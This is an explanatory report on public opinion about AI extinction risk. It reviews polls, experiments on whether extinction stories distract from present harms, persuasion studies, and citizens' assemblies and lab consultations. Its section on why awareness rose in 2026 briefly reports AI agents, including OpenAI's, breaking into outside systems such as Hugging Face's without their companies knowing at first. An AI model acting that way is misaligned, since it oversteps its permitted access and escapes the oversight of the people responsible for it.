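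In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Their answers varied widely. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%. Someone who gives a chance that high can still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

Almost none of the researchers in the London survey were most worried about a lack of public participation in decisions. That category made up 0.1% of the answers, from a handful of people.

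### Other countries

Much less is known about fear of extinction outside the United States and Britain. The Observatory also asked Dutch people its open question, and about 11% named AI, slightly more than the 7% it first found among Americans. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain after a week of public warnings.

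Polls on broader attitudes show large differences between countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. When Pew, an American research organisation, surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

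These differences could reflect people's real opinions, how freely they criticise an official priority to a stranger, or how much of the population a survey can reach. They make it unwise to treat American figures as the views of the public in general. Dreksler and colleagues warn against applying their findings, which come mainly from North America and Europe, to other places.

### Why awareness rose in 2026

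The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI, heavy media coverage and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first about the break-in by OpenAI's agents. An incident like this could plausibly change minds because a loss of control that had been hypothetical had now happened, if only on a small scale.

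The Observatory ran no survey between December and the summer, so the 10-point rise could have come before or after the disclosures.

Other polls show that Americans were turning against AI well before the summer:

- The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives reached 55% in March 2026, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the disclosures, Quinnipiac found 53%.
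- In a separate survey by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, as Semafor reported. Gallup (2026) noted that attitudes had been improving for two years before that, and that young adults soured on AI the most.
- In February, 63% already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

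Pew's 63% in February is almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in October, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer about speed. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, 75% said AI was moving too quickly. In a YouGov poll of 9–11 May, 71% said so (YouGov, 2026). The wording of the questions varied too much to establish a fall, but there is no sign in these polls that more people thought AI was moving too fast after the summer.

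The Annenberg survey offers the best evidence of how awareness changed in the first half of the year, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, first in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly also barely changed, from 42% to 39%. The survey ended before most of the disclosures. If news or events in 2026 greatly increased general awareness of AI, they probably did so after mid-July.

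Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did rise between the two rounds, from 49% to 61%. People reacted to something a company might build near them, much as residents of Cambridge and Ann Arbor were alarmed by local laboratories in the 1970s.

Since March, Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans about AI's effect on society. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. But the rise could be due to chance, because the September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for the change is about 4 points.

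More capable models could also have frightened people who use them, but the share of Annenberg's respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the rounds. Progress in AI may have affected opinion mostly indirectly. If models were weaker, one could not have broken into another company, and lab leaders would have had less reason to call for a slowdown. The disclosures gave journalists something dramatic to report, as Hilgartner and Bosk would have expected. Capability, incidents and coverage are rival explanations, but each also contributes to the next, and polls cannot separate their effects.

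Films and books were probably a minor cause. A rise of 10 points among American adults is about 27 million people. *The AI Doc* sold fewer than 1.25 million tickets in its opening weekend in March. Even if all those viewers started naming AI because of the film, they would make up less than a twentieth of the rise. *Artificial* had not reached the public, and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares came out three months before the December 2025 survey, so the 24% already included any effect on its first readers. Such works may reach more people through reviews and interviews than through their own audiences, but news coverage would then be the more direct cause.

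Changes in awareness and concern since 2023 have also depended on politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, those figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and the same break-ins, so these events cannot fully explain the difference. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed slowing AI development, and many people probably take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust.

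Some fears about AI are common on both sides of the political divide. In Politico's poll, 60% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

The summer's disclosures are a plausible cause of the rise in unprompted awareness, but the polls show little sign that the disclosures changed broader opinions of AI, which had worsened earlier. Monthly surveys with the same open question would largely establish when awareness rose, but not why. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run figures on AI are rare.

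### Do people know the episodes?

No published survey seems to have measured how many people know about Musk's quarrel with Page, the emails from the OpenAI lawsuit, or the reasons the board gave for firing Altman. None seems to have measured how many Americans have seen *The AI Doc*, heard *The Last Invention* or read one of the recent books, either.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 comes closest to measuring public awareness of the dispute. In that poll, 69% of people said they had kept up with reports that the big AI companies wanted development to slow down and oversight to increase. That is surprisingly high for a policy argument, and it suggests that the dispute over pacing had reached well beyond the industry. But respondents did not have to show that they knew anything about it. People often overstate how closely they follow the news, and someone who had only glimpsed a headline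 could honestly say yes.

In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults (2025), the top sources of information about AI included social media, traditional news media and science communicators. Many people may have learned of these episodes from a short clip or a headline, which could leave them knowing that Musk and Altman are feuding but not why the feud matters. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour one source of information over another.

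Pollsters can test knowledge directly. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 American citizens which countries have nuclear weapons. Only 77% correctly identified the United States, and 33% identified France. A similar question could list real episodes from AI's history alongside an invented one, to catch people who claim to recognise everything.

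## What exposure does to opinion: experiments and panel studies

The Existential Risk Observatory's polls show that more Americans name AI as a possible cause of extinction than in 2022, but they don't show that anything people read or watched changed their minds. Polls that find more worry among heavy readers of AI news don't show that the news caused it either, because worried people may look for such news.

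Experimenters get round this by deciding at random who sees a message. If they assign a few thousand people by the equivalent of a coin toss, the groups will be nearly alike in age, politics, earlier worries and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. They can then calculate

effect = average answer of people who saw the message − average answer of people who did not

and if the difference is too large to be chance, the message almost certainly caused it.

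A panel study, in which researchers question the same people several times, gives stronger evidence of cause than a single poll but weaker evidence than an experiment. Researchers can check whether a person's views changed after they read more about AI, instead of comparing that person with someone different. But participants still choose what to read, and a new job among people who often talk about AI could change both their reading and their opinions.

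Experiments make up a small part of this research. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on experiments within surveys. Hardly any of the 251 dealt with artificial general intelligence.

### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords later took a similar view, saying that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

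Some argue that because attention is limited and extinction is a gripping subject, people who hear a lot about it will care less about biased software or deepfakes and put less pressure on governments to deal with them. But people frightened by one danger of a technology may instead become more suspicious of the technology in general.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of this claim that concerns individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

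Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

In Study 1, participants rated whether AI would cause certain harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed two questions, so in Study 2 they asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three ratings. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the answers. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if no headline had any effect, so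 they also corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
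| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point while everyone else stays the same, so the five headlines had a modest effect on beliefs about existential risk. Most of the changes for immediate harms were also upward, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

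The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well think job losses matter less. But the fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and found a change of +0.11. The published P value for that change implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so any true fall among those participants was probably smaller than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

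Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes them as much more worried about present risks. This slightly overstates the result, because they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The similar impact ratings are strange, since extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Many people may have used the top of the scale for anything serious.

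Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so their experiments measured the effect of reading stories about extinction compared with reading no story. They did not test what readers lose when an extinction story replaces one about, for example, a wrongful arrest. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a stricter comparison, in which some AI experts read warnings about advanced technology while others read a *Wired* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk.

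Rankings are also a better test than ratings of whether one danger displaces another, because they make people choose between dangers, while ratings let people worry about all of them at once. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two studies, but their article reports results only for the ratings.

### Whether institutions get distracted

A defender of the distraction claim can accept all of this and reply that the risks compete for newspaper space or legislative time, rather than for each person's concern. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical dangers shifts money and legislators' attention. Every reader could remain just as worried about discrimination while a committee held a hearing on superintelligence instead of one on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of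 Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in funding or regulation.

Two events in autumn 2023 give mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued after months of publicity about the risk of human extinction, dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but a summit attracts far more attention than most of them do.

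Economists have measured this sort of crowding out. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the American government was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or other big news. The Olympics don't affect how badly an earthquake's victims need help, so the difference was probably due to attention. Researchers could similarly check whether newspapers and legislatures neglected AI discrimination in the weeks after a surprising event such as the break-in at Hugging Face. For now, the distraction claim as applied to institutions is plausible but largely untested.

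### Changing beliefs and prompting action

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as change their opinions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times, enough to rank the messages fairly precisely.

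Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while participants more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Their results fit the last explanation better than the first, since weapons of mass destruction, a fairly strong reminder of death, did better than inequality.

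The paper names no outside funder. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI risks and probably paid for the test. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The four were promoting a strategy of campaigning on everyday harms to win rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, that would also help against catastrophe. But they count themselves among those already alarmed by existential risk, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last.

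Three messages are too few to represent a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average score for mental health. Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Existential risk might also have scored higher with better-worded messages.

The scores also only rank the 18 messages against each other, so they don't show how many people each one persuaded. The test didn't require anyone to sign a petition, and in focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the subject with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

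This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous without giving them a reason to ring a politician. Similarly, Jain found that most voters who expected extinction did not make AI a priority. The test also took place in October 2025, before the break-ins of summer 2026, so loss of control may seem less abstract now.

If Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy worked, anger about present harms would lead to rules against future ones, which is nearly the reverse of the distraction claim. They acknowledge that the strategy could stop at superficial measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

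### Asking the same audience before and after

A cheaper method is to show everyone the same thing and ask them the same questions before and after. The Existential Risk Observatory did this with 500 Americans and Dutch people, in groups of 50 that each saw one article or video. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

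In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. On a separate measure, 52% of people who saw an *Economist* piece moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. But with 50 people in a group, the margin of error is about 14 points for *The Economist* and 13 for each Fox item, and comparing the highest and lowest of seven results exaggerates the gap. The items also differed in content, so trust in the outlet is only one possible reason.

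A similar study looked at a live audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026 for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

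*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

Most participants did not change their answer. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range afterwards, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, much less than the median. Participants chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle choose the next range.

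People who knew less beforehand tended to move more:

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that an argument affects people most when it is new to them. But the fall among experts is only two people, and Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity after the event, when a persuasive talk might have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

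The event had no control group, but that matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else could have changed the audience's views in an hour. The bigger problem is that people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have been sceptics who left without completing the second. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, but he and Kestin describe most of these weaknesses themselves.

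The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The event is decent evidence that a book talk can change interested people's views for at least an evening, but poor evidence of how the same talk would affect people who would never choose to attend.

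Most of the people who run these before-and-after tests want the public to worry more. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports that short explanations raised concern in a pilot with 100 participants, and calls outreach the most urgent cause in AI safety. Random assignment would make such results more convincing to people who don't share that aim. Researchers can add it to a before-and-after test, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), where participants answered questions, read one of several briefing packets chosen at random, and answered again.

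### Ten months of ChatGPT in the Dutch news

These studies all measured people within minutes or hours. But in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed Dutch adults through most of 2023 to find out whether the press was spreading panic about ChatGPT. Their main analysis used four survey rounds between January and October, with 1,212 people in the first and 750 in the last.

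They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 news outlets, and estimated how many each person was likely to have seen:

exposure = ln(Σ days per week the person uses outlet i × articles about ChatGPT in outlet i)

The sum covers the four weeks before each round and includes every outlet, with print and online editions counted separately. For example, someone who read a newspaper with 40 such articles five days a week and a website with 20 two days a week would have a sum of 240 and a score of about 5.5. The logarithm keeps a few very heavy readers from dominating the results. For opinions, Dubèl and colleagues also weighted the articles by tone and adjusted for each person's previous answer, to avoid attributing to a newspaper the pessimism that led someone to choose it.

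The share of participants who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%. Among people who had not heard of it, those with more exposure were more likely to learn of it by the next round. For people with otherwise average characteristics, the modeled probability of doing so was 54% with fairly high exposure and 45% with fairly low exposure.

The tone of the news had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 at the start and 3.59 at the end. It was lowest in March and April, at 3.32. By July and August it had recovered to 3.54, after Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction had been in the news. Coverage did not become more negative over the year.

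This is roughly what agenda-setting theory predicts, since the news influenced what people noticed without determining their opinion of it. But the researchers asked about ChatGPT's effect on society, not about extinction. Their measure of exposure was also crude, because participants reported their reading habits only once, at the start, and nobody recorded which articles they opened. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, so the researchers could have missed a weak influence on opinion, though the effect on awareness was strong enough to detect.

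### What a fair test of a film would need

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch a documentary about AI or listen to a podcast about it. In 2023, the Observatory listed both formats as subjects for future research.

A study on another subject shows how to test whether media exposure changes opinion. *A Randomized Controlled Study on the Effects of a Documentary* examined whether a film about pain affected students' empathy and their attitudes to older people. A coin toss decided who watched it and who watched a neutral documentary. Both groups spent 90 minutes in the same room and filled in the same questionnaires before and after. The neutral film was important because watching any documentary, or answering the same questions twice, might change people's answers a little.

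This was a small pilot, and the students answered straight after the film. A test of *The AI Doc* would need to question people again weeks later, and to check what they had learned as well as how they felt. It would also need many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a share p₁ to a share p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

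people. If 34% of the control group named AI as a likely cause of extinction, researchers would need about 370 people in each group to detect a rise to 44%, and about 1,450 to detect a rise to 39%. They could send the film to people at home, but some would stop watching. The researchers would have to keep those people in the analysis, because the ones who finish are likely to be more interested in AI than the rest.

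Such a test might find that a film changes opinions about particular people and events more than general outlook. *Impact of Films*, which tested young people's attitudes before and after a film, cites earlier research in which *JFK* changed what viewers thought caused President Kennedy's assassination but generally not their political beliefs. *Artificial* could likewise lower people's opinion of Altman without affecting whether they want stricter laws.

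Even a large effect on viewers may hardly register in a national poll. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that received 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If each view came from a different American adult and 40% of them started naming AI as a likely cause of extinction, that would be 720,000 people, or about 0.3% of American adults. The 40% is a generous guess based on the Observatory's first test, in which an average of 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

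## Attempts to give the public a part in decisions

A film or a news story may persuade someone that AI is dangerous, but it gives that person no way to influence a lab. Ordinary polls give people little more influence. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls instead give a few dozen or a few hundred people the time and information to study a question, then pass on their conclusions. If Downs was right, participants should learn quickly, provided they expect their answer to matter.

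### From the draw to the recommendations

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step:

1. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. EPFL wrote to them with a survey about AI and asked who could spare four days. It received 734 replies, and 177 of those people volunteered.
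2. The organisers drew 40 volunteers in a weighted lottery, which raised or lowered each person's chances so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.
3. Over the first weekend, the participants questioned experts and two members of parliament, then sorted their own concerns into eight groups.
4. Two weeks later, they narrowed these to five issues and agreed on objectives for each.
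5. On the last day, they drafted proposals in small groups, debated them together, voted where they disagreed and edited the final wording on a large screen.

Only one in 40 of the people invited replied and volunteered. University graduates made up 44% of those who replied and 49% of the volunteers, but the lottery reduced their share to 38% of the assembly. A lottery can only correct for traits the organisers measured and chose to balance, so the group may still have been unusually interested in AI.

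EPFL asked broadly what people hoped for and feared from AI and what should be done, and let the participants choose the issues. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. No authority had promised to adopt any of them, and the organisers call them a working basis for further discussion.

None of the proposals mentions superintelligence, although 63% of people in the survey had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants' opening message does ask for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. The participants may not have addressed the larger danger because they were asked for proposals that Swiss society and politicians could carry out, and the leading labs are in other countries.

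The assembly also shows how hard it is for an organiser to stay neutral. An EPFL professor gave the introductory talk on AI, and one proposal was for long-term research funding, with EPFL listed as the first example of a possible recipient. On average, participants left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out. None of this shows that EPFL steered them, but a different host would have been wiser.

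### Deliberative polls and the Colorado law

A deliberative poll also begins with a random sample, but it ends with a second survey instead of agreed proposals. The organisers first ask everyone's opinion. They then send out balanced briefing materials, divide people into small groups for discussion, let the groups put questions to a panel of experts, and repeat the original survey. Participants answer privately, so nobody has to go along with the rest of the group. Opinions can also change because of the news, so a control group answers the survey without deliberating:

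effect of deliberation = participants' change − control group's change

If support for a rule rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group, deliberation would account for 9 of the 12 percentage points gained among participants.

In October 2025 Stanford researchers used this method to examine a Colorado law on software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that make or use such software. The law covers neither generative AI, such as chatbots, nor superintelligence.

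The Colorado groups had only 52 and 67 people, so on a question that divides people evenly, chance alone could put them as much as 18 percentage points apart. Comparing each person's answers before and after reduces that problem, but only a fairly large change in Coloradans' opinions would be distinguishable from chance.

Stanford convened the poll, so Colorado's legislators did not have to respond to the participants. Legislators had postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June, according to Government Technology. In the autumn of 2025, the governor asked business, education and consumer advocates to settle what should replace the law. They agreed on a plan the following March, TSS Colorado reported in *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The poll participants may have understood the law well, but they lacked the working group's influence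 over it.

Critics doubt that anyone can learn enough in a few days to judge a technology that experts still argue about. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) responds by dividing the work between specialists and citizens. Specialists should diagnose technical failures, because that requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. Citizens are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and for what benefit, and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. They can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

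*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to AI development. Few people can choose between model designs, but many have a view on properties that depend on the design, such as whether anyone can explain the system's decisions. The paper's first point for public input is whether developers should build the system at all.

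Citizens' assemblies are a good way to decide most questions about values. They are less suited to superintelligence, because deciding how much risk is acceptable doesn't help without some estimate of the actual risk, and experts' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. An assembly can't settle that disagreement, but neither can a legislature or a chief executive, and they make decisions anyway. The practical difficulty is choosing the experts, since an assembly that heard only from Yudkowsky would probably reach different conclusions from one that heard only from LeCun.

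### What became of the labs' trials of 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic experimented with public input in 2023. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, consulted Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. In a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Zaremba says OpenAI was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy, and asks where such systems fail.

That May, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI, saying at the outset that the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the winning projects. Members of the American public discussed how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into a draft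 policy, experts and the public revised it, and participants voted. At least three quarters of participants supported each final policy. The team could complete the process in two weeks with more than 1,500 people for about $10,000.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. During training, a model uses such a list of principles, called a "constitution", to criticise and improve its own answers. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in some areas, which suggests that public input can improve a product as well as make it more legitimate.

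The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised OpenAI's grant programme. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she writes with disappointment that it never amounted to anything close to what the company's reach could support. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users, but mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

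The trials had some effect. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had taken a principle on respect for disability rights from the public experiment and added it to the constitution for Claude 3. OpenAI set up a team to continue its work. In August 2025 the company compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept. The participants had advised on a chatbot's manners and fairness, but neither lab had asked them whether it should build superintelligence or how quickly.

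### Who chooses the question

Companies have continued to hold consultations, mostly about their products. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the first of these two. In another consultation, 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed privacy and user controls for wearable AI devices, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

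In November 2025, 503 Americans and Indians took part in a forum on AI agents with six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an action becomes final. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

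Those checks can remove slanted wording, but they do not change the topic participants are given. The participants discussed how companies should develop and deploy agents, which largely assumes that companies will do so. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on. None of the companies quoted in Stanford's announcement named anything it would change. Organisers could reduce this problem by letting participants add questions, as EPFL did, or by having critics of the sponsor help write the agenda.

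The Collective Intelligence Project runs surveys called Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. In the ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions about what part AI should play in democracy. According to the project, about 50% wanted an AI that helps them understand community issues while they decide, and 4% wanted an AI to decide for them. Nearly half said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything. The project recruited through Prolific, and 67% of participants were under 35, so the figures don't represent the world's population. Participants also gave opinions on AI's role in government rather than on who should govern AI, and no government or lab had agreed to act on the results.

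Researchers at Google DeepMind studied a topic closer to the dispute over existential risk. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion themselves, sending an AI agent to speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, although the others in it were AI agents imitating people. Participants rated being represented by an agent as nearly as fair.

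Agents could let millions of people contribute, but they also create a new way to cheat. In separate simulations, people got more of what they wanted by telling their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less. In an assembly of people, a facilitator can at least ask a talkative participant to let others speak.

### When a government asks

The best-known assembly that led to a law took place in Taiwan. In 2024, scammers were using deepfakes to advertise fraudulent investments on social media. Tang recounts that the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people to represent the population. They met in 44 online rooms of about ten people, where AI helped run the discussions but had no vote. An idea went forward only if its author could convince the rest of the room.

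The participants supported three measures. Advertisers would have to prove their identity, platforms that carried unsigned scam advertisements would be liable for victims' losses, and the government could slow traffic to platforms that ignored the rules. According to Tang, more than 85% were happy with the package and the others said they could live with it. Tang adds that the advertisements were regulated by law within two months and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025.

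Tang was the minister in charge, so this account should be read with some caution. The online assembly met in March 2024 and the legislature passed its main anti-fraud law in July, so "two months" is probably the time it took to produce a draft. The law also contained measures against phone and bank fraud, and nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the advertising rules. Still, the government consulted the public and then made foreign technology companies follow much of the public's advice. Tang says that Taiwan's digital ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk.

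The case partly answers the objection that assemblies have no power over private firms, since a government that agrees with an assembly can pass a law. Taiwan could regulate these platforms because they sell advertising there, but it could not have used the same law to stop a Californian lab from training a model.

Snohomish County, in Washington state, asked residents how its own government should use AI, an easier question and one entirely within the county's control. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends in 2026 and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county still had to decide what to do with their advice.

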